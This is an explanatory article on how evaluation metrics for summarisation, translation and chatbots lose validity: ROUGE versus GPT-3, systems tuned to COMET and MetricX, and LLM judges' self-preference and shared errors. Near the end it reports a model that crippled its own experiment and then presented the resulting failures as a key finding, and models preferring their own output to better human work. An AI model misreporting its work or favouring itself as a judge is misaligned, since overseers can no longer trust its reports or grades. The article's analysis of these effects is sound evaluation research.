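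The human ratings could also be at fault, since 100 articles may be too few for raters to distinguish two similar systems. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures the best estimates the data allow. BERTScore kept more of its correlation, which fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the fifth of SummEval pairs that it scored closest. This is some evidence that noisy ratings are not the whole explanation, although the two metrics were not compared on the same pairs.

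Large gaps in ROUGE scores usually reflected real differences in quality, so a long series of small gains should produce better systems on average, even if many of the individual gains are false. Researchers therefore did not dismiss two decades of rising scores as an illusion, and they came to trust differences of about 5 points or more. GPT-3's summaries then provided a counterexample to that rule.

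### GPT-3 against systems trained on the references

Until 2022, the leading summarisers were language models that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on many thousands of articles paired with reference summaries. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, could summarise an article from a one-line instruction. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with BRIO, the best fine-tuned system at the time, and T0, a model that follows instructions but had also been trained on the standard summarisation datasets.

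For the human comparison, the study collected 100 articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all published between March and June 2022 so that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen them. Three people read the three summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. They received no definition of quality and judged by what they would like to see while browsing the web. For the ROUGE scores, the study used 500 articles from each of the standard test sets, including XSum for the BBC. These sets come with reference summaries.

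| | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best summary, CNN 2022 | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| Worst summary, CNN 2022 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Best summary, BBC 2022 | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| Worst summary, BBC 2022 | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| ROUGE-L, CNN test set | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| ROUGE-L, DailyMail test set | 39.2 | 34.0 | 28.1 |
| ROUGE-L, XSum test set | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |

Readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries on both news sources, yet its ROUGE-L score was 7 to 20 points below BRIO's. On BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranked the three systems in exactly the reverse of the readers' order. About 30% of BRIO's BBC summaries were obvious failures, such as a caption in place of a summary. Goyal and colleagues replaced these before showing them to anyone, which helped BRIO in the human comparison.

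The comparison is not strictly a validation of ROUGE, because the human judgments and ROUGE scores were for summaries of different articles. GPT-3's BBC summaries were also longer than BRIO's (about 28 words versus 20), which may have led some readers to prefer them. The three readers unanimously chose GPT-3's summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles. But none of these weaknesses plausibly explains a reversal as large as the one on BBC articles.

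Other metrics of the time had the same problem as ROUGE. BERTScore and the other reference-based metrics in the study also failed to rank GPT-3 first on either source. Goyal and colleagues then tried seven metrics that compare a summary with the article instead of a reference, and none reproduced the readers' ranking on both sources. Some of these metrics were trained on reference summaries as examples of good output, and the others had been tested only on fine-tuned systems.

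### Weak references, style and range restriction

These results show system-dependent bias, like BLEU's bias against Systran. Range restriction cannot explain them. It makes a metric's ranking of similar systems unreliable, but readers saw a large difference between GPT-3 and BRIO, and ROUGE showed a large difference in the opposite direction. The bias could come from bad references or from a difference in style between GPT-3 and good references.

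The references had serious faults because nobody wrote them to serve as references. In CNN/DailyMail, they are the bullet points that the websites published with each story. In XSum, the reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the system receives the rest. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a system can match it fully only by guessing. A system trained on thousands of such references learns to add unsupported details.

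In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate the reference summaries of 100 articles from each dataset, along with summaries by ten large language models and two fine-tuned systems. Three workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The workers judged only 37% of the XSum references faithful, compared with 58% of BRIO's summaries and 97% of those by the best version of GPT-3 given an instruction but no examples.

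The next table sets the references' own ratings beside ROUGE-L's system-level Kendall correlation with the workers' ratings.

| Dataset and quality | Rating of the references | ROUGE-L's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | 84% | 0.54 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 37% | −0.27 |
| XSum, coherence | 4.13 | 0.71 |
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 3.94 | 0.72 |
| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 3.20 | 0.48 |
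| XSum, relevance | 3.00 | 0.30 |

ROUGE-L correlated best with human ratings of the qualities that the references themselves had. Six data points cannot prove that the references were the cause, so Zhang and colleagues also paid freelance writers to write new reference summaries for 50 articles from each dataset. Workers judged 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful, compared with an average of 64% for the original references across the two datasets. With the new references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to clearly positive, so bad references were a major cause of ROUGE's failure on that dataset.

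Unfaithful references explain less of ROUGE-L's failure on CNN/DailyMail, where most references were faithful and the metric's correlation with relevance was 0.72. Even there, ROUGE-L scored the fine-tuned systems too high compared with the large language models. Among the language models alone, people usually preferred the higher-scoring model when it led by more than 5 points.

One likely source of this bias is that some models imitate the references' style. CNN/DailyMail references mostly reuse the article's wording, include many names and figures, and focus on its opening. BRIO's summaries share these traits, whereas GPT-3's cover more of the article in less detail. T0's scores are consistent with this explanation. T0 outscored GPT-3 on the three test sets whose training data it had seen, but on a fourth, Newsroom, which it had not trained on, GPT-3 scored 22.2 on ROUGE-L and T0 scored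 21.4.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the best GPT-3 model five XSum references as examples. The share of faithful summaries dropped from 97% to 77%. A developer who trains a system to write like the references is in effect tuning it to ROUGE, and the system can learn the references' faults along with their wording.

This bias does not depend on the particular weaknesses of GPT-3, an old model by the standards of 2026. Any model that summarises from an instruction, without training on a dataset's references, is likely to differ from them in style, and there is no reason to expect a better model to differ less.

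Better references would not remove the style problem, because good writers also have a style. Passages copied from the article averaged about 2 words in the freelancers' summaries, which paraphrased heavily, and about 12 words in GPT-3's. ROUGE would penalise that difference even if readers did not care about it. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of summaries, six annotators liked the freelancers' and GPT-3's equally well overall, but some consistently preferred the freelancers' and others GPT-3's. Their agreement on which summary was better was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). One annotator had written some of the freelance summaries, in the same paraphrasing style as the others, yet preferred GPT-3's in 57% of cases.

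The annotators agreed more, with an alpha of 0.32, when they only had to say which summary contained more facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest evaluating summaries in a specific application, where the users' needs determine which qualities matter most.

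## Learned translation metrics and the systems tuned to them

Translation researchers tried to overcome the weaknesses of overlap metrics by training neural networks to predict human ratings. These learned metrics can give a good score to a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. By 2022 the best of them agreed with professional raters far more closely than BLEU did. But in WMT's 2025 evaluation, BLEU ranked translation systems more accurately than COMET or MetricX, two leading learned metrics, partly because developers had tuned some systems to such metrics.

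### How COMET and MetricX work

COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, builds on a language model trained on text in many languages. In the version called COMET-22, this model converts the source, the translation and the reference into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. Further layers of the network combine the three embeddings into a single score. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error on translations that people have rated:

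training error = the average of (predicted score − human rating)²

According to Lavie and colleagues, COMET-22's ratings came mainly from WMT's 2017 to 2019 evaluations. CometKiwi, a related metric, uses only the source and the translation, so it can score translations that have no reference.

Google's MetricX applies the same idea to larger models. For MetricX-25, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*) trained the openly available language model Gemma 3 on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. They used only direct assessments in the first stage and added MQM scores in the second. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024, *MetricX-24*) had also trained the previous version on artificial examples to make it more robust.

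A learned metric can become more accurate than the people whose ratings it was trained on, because random errors in single ratings largely cancel out over many thousands of examples. Biases that the raters share remain. COMET-22 was trained on the kind of ratings that professional translators later contradicted, so it may have acquired some of the raters' preference for literal translation.

### The case against BLEU in 2022

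Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, compared 20 metrics with MQM ratings by professional translators and trained annotators. The texts were news, social media posts, e-commerce pages and chats, translated from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. The organisers ranked the metrics in 201 settings, which differed in language, type of text and level of comparison, and averaged the ranks. Pairwise accuracy on whole systems made up a quarter of the result.

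| Metric | Type | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL | Learned | 1.20 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 1.32 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 3.27 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 3.88 |
| chrF | Overlap | 4.70 |
| BLEU | Overlap | 5.31 |

In the paper, whose subtitle includes the phrase "Stop Using BLEU", BLEU ranked last of the 13 metrics that use a reference. The learned metrics led on all four types of text.

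The human ratings behind this result were much better than those behind most earlier comparisons, but the conditions suited learned metrics. The evaluation covered only three language pairs, and the organisers encouraged developers to train their metrics on MQM ratings from the two previous years, so the test closely resembled the training data. Google and Unbabel, which develop MetricX and COMET, also paid for the ratings.

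Large language models then began to replace specialised translation systems, and metrics trained on older output might have misjudged the new translations. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, using translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese. They concluded that learned metrics still performed well on the language models' translations and again did better than BLEU and chrF. But they also cite a study of biomedical texts in which trained metrics appeared to have overfitted to the kinds of text that WMT uses.

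### How developers tune a system to a metric

Developers can tune a translation system to a metric without retraining the system. In reranking, the system generates many candidate translations of a sentence, a reference-free metric such as CometKiwi scores them, and the system outputs the highest-scoring one.

A metric that needs a reference cannot be used this way directly, because a new text has no reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the other candidates in its place. From N candidates y₁ to y_N, it outputs the y with the highest value of

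(1/N) × [metric(y, y₁) + metric(y, y₂) + … + metric(y, y_N)]

This is the candidate that the metric rates as most similar, on average, to all the candidates.

Freitag and colleagues added MBR translations to the 2022 evaluation to make it harder for the metrics. They drew 256 candidates per sentence from an ordinary translation model and used BLEU, COMET-20 and BLEURT-20, another learned metric, to select among them. The table shows the MQM penalty points that human raters gave the selected translations; lower is better.

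| Metric used to select | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.96 | 3.00 | 1.85 |
| COMET-20 | 1.08 | 2.87 | 2.10 |
| BLEURT-20 | 1.11 | 2.51 | – |

The Chinese–English translations selected with BLEURT-20 came from a baseline model but had the second-best human score of any machine system, so selecting with a learned metric can produce good translations. For German and Russian, however, the raters found fewer errors in the translations selected with BLEU than in those selected with COMET-20. The differences are small, but they suggest that the metric that agrees best with raters on existing translations is not always the best one for choosing new ones.

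Developers can also build the metric into training. In reinforcement learning, the system writes translations, the metric scores them, and training makes high-scoring translations more likely. Direct Quality Optimization, a method published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), uses a reference-free metric in place of human preferences. Its developers reported that human evaluations improved as well as automatic scores.

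An LLM judge can also serve as the reward. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) used one to train a translation model for the company Cohere. This step improved adequacy but made translations worse in a few languages with little training data, where the judge was weak. The model's average score fell from 80.1 to 80.0, and a further round of training on the problem cases raised it to 81.8. An LLM judge also produced those averages, and the developers had used the same scoring method to select training data. Part of the model's gain, from 71.3 after the first of five training steps to 81.8 after the last, may therefore reflect tuning to the judge.

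### Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

Choosing the candidate with the highest score selects for quality, but also for errors in the metric's favour. Suppose that a system writes five translations of one sentence:

| Candidate | True quality | Metric's error | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | −4 | 80 |
| 2 | 82 | +5 | 87 |
| 3 | 80 | −1 | 79 |
| 4 | 78 | +2 | 80 |
| 5 | 76 | −2 | 74 |

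The five candidates have an average quality of 80, and the metric's errors on them average zero, so the metric is unbiased over them. Picking the highest-scoring candidate raises the metric score by 7 points, from an average of 80 to 87, but only 2 of those points are a gain in quality and the other 5 are metric error.

To see how the effect grows with the number of candidates, assume that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations q and s. Let m be the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. On average, picking the best-scoring of N candidates gives

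gain in metric score = m × √(q² + s²)

gain in quality = m × q² / √(q² + s²)

With q = 3 and s = 4, the metric correlates with quality at 0.6 and the gains are as follows.

| Candidates | Gain in metric score | Gain in quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

Choosing from more candidates gives better translations, but 64% of every gain in the metric score is error. A longer test set doesn't remove this error, because selection tends to inflate the score of every sentence.

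Suppose a second system writes one translation per sentence, with quality 8 points above the first system's average candidate. If the first system uses the metric to pick the best of 100 candidates, the second system is still 3.5 points better, but the metric scores its translations 4.5 points lower. The metric now has a system-dependent bias in favour of the system that used it. A metric with unrelated errors would rank the two systems correctly, while a closely related metric would share part of the bias.

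Real metrics also make far larger errors on some kinds of translation than a normal distribution would predict. A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain such a translation. In 2022 Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to look for these cases and found that decoding with COMET could select untranslated copies of the source and translations with wrong numbers.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues came across a similar problem while preparing machine-made references for WMT 2026 (*In the Blind*, 2026). They had up to 26 candidate translations of each of 3,277 documents and initially used MetricX-24 and CometKiwi to choose among them. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, but most of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. For one film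 dialogue, three learned metrics all ranked a Russian translation first, so no weighting of the three would have selected the correct Kazakh translation.

Kanojia and colleagues then selected translations by MetricX alone, penalising those in the wrong language, and human raters scored the results. On a 100-point scale, the selected translations were within 2 points of the strongest competing systems when they came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 14 to 17 points behind when they came from a smaller model specialised in translation. Gemini's own competition entry scored about the same on both groups of documents, so the second group was not harder. Kanojia and colleagues blame the selection, and warn that developers may have tuned some of the candidate systems to the same family of metrics.

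### The 2025 results

In 2025 Lavie and colleagues compared scores from 48 automatic raters with human scores. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The middle column repeats the system-level comparison without the translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them to metrics.

| Metric | System level (SPA), all systems | System level, likely tuned systems removed | Segment level |
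|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

BLEU and chrF, the two overlap metrics, ranked whole systems better than COMET-22 and MetricX-25 did, reversing the order of 2022. With the tuned systems excluded, COMET-22 gained 0.06 and matched BLEU, while BLEU, chrF and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Other versions of COMET also gained. One would expect this if developers had tuned systems to COMET and its relatives but not to BLEU.

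The comparison is weakened because the organisers had to guess which systems were tuned. They mostly kept general-purpose language models and public translation services, some of which could also have been tuned. Removing systems also changes the mix of quality among the rest, and the agreement of one small LLM judge fell by 0.09. But a change in the mix alone would not obviously raise the COMET family's agreement and leave BLEU's unchanged.

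Tuning can account for COMET-22's deficit against BLEU in 2025, but not for the disappearance of its 2022 lead. Lavie and colleagues list several other possible reasons:

- They had deliberately chosen source texts that were difficult to translate.
- The segments were longer, often whole paragraphs, so there were fewer of them for each language pair.
- The evaluation covered more languages, and the translations varied more in quality.

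Longer segments and new languages could plausibly hurt learned metrics more than BLEU. COMET-22 was trained on ratings of single sentences in a limited set of languages, whereas BLEU uses no training data. Fewer segments make the results noisier but give BLEU no obvious advantage. Weak references don't explain BLEU's lead either, since BLEU did worse, relative to its own average, in the language pairs where the reference ranked low.

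BLEU was not consistently better than COMET-22 at spotting the worst translations, which is evidence against the idea that it did well by catching systems that wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations with a human score below 10 out of 100, using F1, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged translations that were bad. For English–Bhojpuri, BLEU reached 39% and COMET-22 30%, but for English–Serbian, BLEU reached only 18% and COMET-22 42%. A second human annotator reached 78% for Bhojpuri and 86% for Serbian.

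The organisers also checked whether soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) explained the strong showing of the older metrics. Their SPA calculation averages segment scores, which is not the correct way to compute BLEU or chrF for a whole test set. Ordinary pairwise accuracy avoids this problem and gave almost the same results, with 0.767 for BLEU, 0.783 for chrF and 0.701 for COMET-22. Lavie and colleagues call the older metrics' performance surprising and say it needs further analysis.

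GPT-4.1 was the best of these metrics at scoring whole systems, but it was worse than BLEU at scoring single segments. This may be because its scores for single translations are noisy but have little consistent bias. Averaging over a test set would then remove much of the error, but this would not help when choosing between two translations of the same paragraph.

BLEU could not be used for English–Italian and English–Maasai because they had no references. The learned metric MetricX-25 can work without references, but this was of limited value on these two pairs, where its average SPA was 0.583, compared with 0.725 for GPT-4.1.

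### The 2026 results

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces WMT's 2026 results for eight priority language pairs. It has no figure for BLEU but includes spBLEU, which counts sequences of word pieces instead of whole words. The new segment-level measure correlates differences in metric score with differences in human score between translations that raters saw on the same screen.

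| Metric | System level (SPA) | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Overlap metrics again ranked systems better than COMET-22, though by less than in 2025. On single segments, COMET-22 was slightly better than chrF, and the LLM judges were far better than both. All the system-level figures have risen since 2025, but the language pairs differ, and *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) notes that the raters used the contrastive form of ESA for the first time, so the rise does not mean that the metrics improved.

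chrF's high score may be partly due to a wide spread in quality among the systems. For 2026, WMT's organisers had planned to sample weak systems less and less often as the evaluation went on, rather than drop them by automatic score. Pairs that contain a weak system are easy to rank. If 60% of pairs were so unequal that every metric scored a perfect 1 on them, chrF's SPA of 0.890 would correspond to 0.73 on the remaining pairs, COMET-22's to 0.66 and Gemini's to 0.81. A wide spread would therefore make chrF look more reliable than it is for comparing similar systems. But it would also raise COMET-22's score, so it can't by itself explain why chrF scored higher than COMET-22.

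The references are another possible reason, since WMT (2026) had planned to base them on machine translations. If a strong system produced the first draft of a reference, chrF would rank other strong systems with similar wording highly because of that similarity rather than their quality.

Kanojia and colleagues could test part of this explanation, because 1,363 of the segments also had a translation that a person had written from scratch. They ranked 30 systems by chrF against both their own machine-made references and the human-written ones. The Kendall correlation with the ranking from human evaluation was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human-written ones, so machine-made references gave chrF no general advantage. However, the machine-made references did distort the top of the ranking. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of them, had the highest chrF score against them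 but came eighth in the human evaluation. The test included only six language pairs and no references that people had made by correcting machine output.

### Whether learned metrics are sound successors to BLEU

BLEU is a poor choice as a main metric for translation, but the 2025 and 2026 results do not support replacing it with COMET or MetricX in every case. The learned metrics had a large lead in 2022, measured against good human ratings, but the tests covered familiar languages, short segments, and systems that developers had mostly not tuned to those metrics. A developer comparing two untuned systems under similar conditions still has good reason to prefer COMET to BLEU, but COMET is no longer the safer choice for ranking systems from many developers, some of whom may have used it in training.

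BLEU's recent results also depend on how little developers now optimise for it. In the 2005 NIST competition, most of the statistical systems had been tuned to BLEU, and it underrated the entry that human judges liked best. In 2025 developers were tuning to learned metrics instead, and BLEU benefited because it was not a target. If WMT went back to ranking systems by BLEU, developers would have a reason to tune to it again. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training, and this applies to both BLEU and COMET.

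In 2025 and 2026, LLM judges agreed with people's ratings of whole systems better than both overlap and learned metrics did. Excluding the systems that were likely tuned to a metric barely changed GPT-4.1's results as a judge in 2025, but that was before Cohere described training its 2026 model with an LLM judge as the reward. As more developers do the same, LLM judges could develop the bias that COMET has now.

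A judge can also favour a system that was not tuned to it. The main scores in *Hy-MT3* are averages from two LLM judges, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is also one of the translation systems being compared. In reasoning mode it ranks first on these scores, averaging 94.1 out of 100, but it ranks fourth when the judge is a third language model that is not among the competitors. Without human ratings of the same translations, it is unclear whether DeepSeek's model is the best translator or scores its own style too highly.

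## Language models as judges of stronger models

Many chatbot requests, such as those for travel advice or a short story, have no single right answer to use as a reference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could replace human raters for such answers. GPT-4's choices matched those of human raters in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as human raters agreed with each other. LLM judges soon became the usual way to compare chatbots.

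The MT-Bench test had 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that included writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three much smaller open models, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, and if it picked different winners, the pair counted as a tie. The table gives the agreement on the opening questions.

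| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with people | 85% | 66% |
| People with each other | 81% | 63% |
| Expected by chance | 50% | 33% |

Leaving out ties removes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4's judgments and people's, presumably the ones that were hardest to judge. GPT-4's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Results were similar on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with users' votes there 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them.

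These figures depend on which models took part. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six, so it judged only its own answers and those of weaker models. Many comparisons were also one-sided, and LLaMA-13B won only 2% of its coding comparisons. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. If all six models had been close in quality, the study would have reported about 70%, even with the same judge and raters. This is range restriction again, and it doesn't show whether the judge makes more errors on better answers.

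*Judging the Judges* (2024) found that a judge can tell models apart without agreeing closely with people on individual answers. Random errors largely cancel out over many questions, unlike errors that favour one of the models.

### Testing a judge that stays the same

Testing whether LLM judges are losing validity as BLEU did would require holding the judge fixed and measuring whether its agreement with experts falls as the judged models improve. The judge would grade answers from several generations of models to the same questions. Equally careful experts would grade the same answers, and the comparison would use pairs with similar gaps in quality. Few studies come close to this. Most validation studies instead test many judges on one fixed set of answers, as did three large audits in 2026.

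*PRBench* (2025) tested older judges on newer models. Two experts and several LLM judges graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 professional tasks, marking whether each answer met each criterion on an expert-written list. GPT-4.1, which is older than both models, agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.605, and o4-mini at 0.603. The experts agreed with each other at 0.589, so these judges had not fallen behind on this task. However, checking an answer against given criteria is much easier than deciding unaided which of two expert-level answers is better. The study also covers only one generation of models, so it cannot show a trend.

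An invented example shows how a fixed judge could fall behind the models it grades. Suppose a judge would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and marks an answer as right only if it matches its own. An older model answers 50 questions correctly, all of them among the judge's 70, and happens to share 6 of the judge's wrong answers, so it scores 56. A newer model answers 90 correctly, including the judge's 70, and shares 2 of the judge's wrong answers, so it scores 72. A third model, a copy of the judge that gives the same answers, gets 70 right but scores 100.

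| Model | Correct answers | Judge's score | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 56 | 94% |
| Newer model | 90 | 72 | 78% |
| Copy of the judge | 70 | 100 | 70% |

The same judge is less accurate on the better model. It shrinks a 40-point lead to 16 points because it marks down correct answers that it would have gotten wrong. It also ranks a copy of itself above a model that is 20 points better, because the copy makes the same mistakes as the judge. Real judges can also check an argument or a calculation instead of only comparing answers with their own. How much this reduces these errors is an empirical question.

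### Answers the judge could not produce itself

*JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on hard questions with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark kept only the questions it got right sometimes but not always. Each of the 350 test pairs contains one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o, so a judge cannot rely on differences in style between models. When GPT-4o judged these pairs itself, it picked the right answer in 57% of them, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it was told to work out its own answer first. It was right in 51% of pairs on knowledge questions, 54% on reasoning, 60% on coding and 75% on maths.

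Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured the link between answering and judging directly. People labelled 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect, and LLM judges graded the same answers. A judge could agree well with the labels overall and still do badly on the questions that it could not answer itself. Its overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions:

accuracy = k × a₁ + (1 − k) × a₀

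where k is the share of questions that the judge can answer, a₁ is its accuracy on those and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. If a₁ is 95% and a₀ is 60%, a judge that can answer nine questions in ten is right 91.5% of the time. If it can answer only four in ten, it is right 74% of the time. Developers move to harder questions as models improve, because easy ones no longer separate good models. A judge validated on the old questions can thus lose accuracy without any change in the judge.

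A common reply is that checking an answer may be easier than producing it. Someone who could not find a proof may still be able to follow one. GPT-4o's results on *JudgeBench* partly fit this, because a judge can check each step of a calculation but often can't check a statement of fact unless it already knows the fact. But only 56 of the pairs were on maths, so GPT-4o's true accuracy on maths could be between about 62% and 84%.

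Zheng and colleagues found cases where GPT-4 had more trouble checking an answer than solving the problem itself. In 20 trials on maths problems, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, including on an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately. The answers it was grading had misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but it often copied the mistake into its own working. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate session and then received its own solution as a reference.

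That remedy only works for problems the judge can solve. For the others, Krumdick and colleagues recommend a correct reference written by a person. With such references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human labels better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with machine-written references. A good reference can therefore make up for a weak judge. But the experts who write the references have to know more than the models being graded, and in translation, raters no longer reliably rank human references above the best machine output.

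Developers can also replace the judge with a better one, whereas BLEU's formula never improved. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. The table shows four of the judges. Kappa measures their agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench and with the known right answers on *JudgeBench*.

| Judge | Released | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, *JudgeBench* | *JudgeBench* pairs judged correctly |
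|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 96% |

(GPT-4o's 67% is not comparable with the 57% in the original study, which used a different prompt.) In less than two years, judges' accuracy on these pairs rose from little better than chance to nearly perfect. GPT-5.4 might have done even better with step-by-step reasoning, which Norman and colleagues switched off to keep the judges comparable.

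However, the answers still come from GPT-4o, so the newer judges were grading a weaker model. The results show that Claude Opus 4.6 can judge the models of 2024, but not whether it can tell right from wrong among its own answers to questions as hard for it as these were for GPT-4o. Testing this would require a new set of questions for each generation of models.

### Self-preference and shared errors

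A judge that gives its own answers high scores may be biased, or its answers may really be better. Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under an LLM judge with its win rate under human raters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered the data too limited to establish a bias. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style can easily change its quality.

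Later studies found self-preference more consistently. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, every judge favoured its own output, although GPT-4o did so only slightly. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen also favoured each other in nine of 12 combinations. That is weak evidence on its own, because 12 coin tosses produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

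*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce a judge's bias towards its own outputs and could make it worse. If so, replacing an old judge with a stronger one addresses the lack of competence but not this bias.

The research organisation Epoch AI found the problem in some of the strongest models of late 2026. It gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research, and its staff grade the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a clean, simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer,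 then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In a second round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), models preferred their own output to better human work. This could be self-preference, or the models may have been unable to recognise why the human work was better. Testing whether they also prefer their own output to equally flawed work by other models would help to separate the two explanations.

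Self-preference also extends to models that resemble the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measures how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would choose the same option on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

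Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A new judge from another company may therefore make many of the same errors as the models it grades. This is system-dependent bias, like BLEU's bias in favour of statistical systems, but it is harder to notice because the judge and the model it grades can make the same plausible mistake.

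### When judges agree with each other more than with people

Shared errors can also make several judges look more trustworthy than they are. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared 12 models with experts in judging replies to hateful posts. When OLMo 2 32B chose between two replies, its average kappa was 0.390 with the other models but 0.107 with the experts. On coherence, its kappa was 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.214 with the experts. Noisy expert ratings could lower agreement with the experts, but they would explain the whole difference only if the experts agreed with each other barely above chance.

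In another study, noise explains much more of the disagreement between LLM judges and people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three people rated legal reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41 among the LLM judges but only 0.09 among the people. Each LLM judge's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. The study concludes that the LLM judges follow a shared pattern of their own instead of human judgment.

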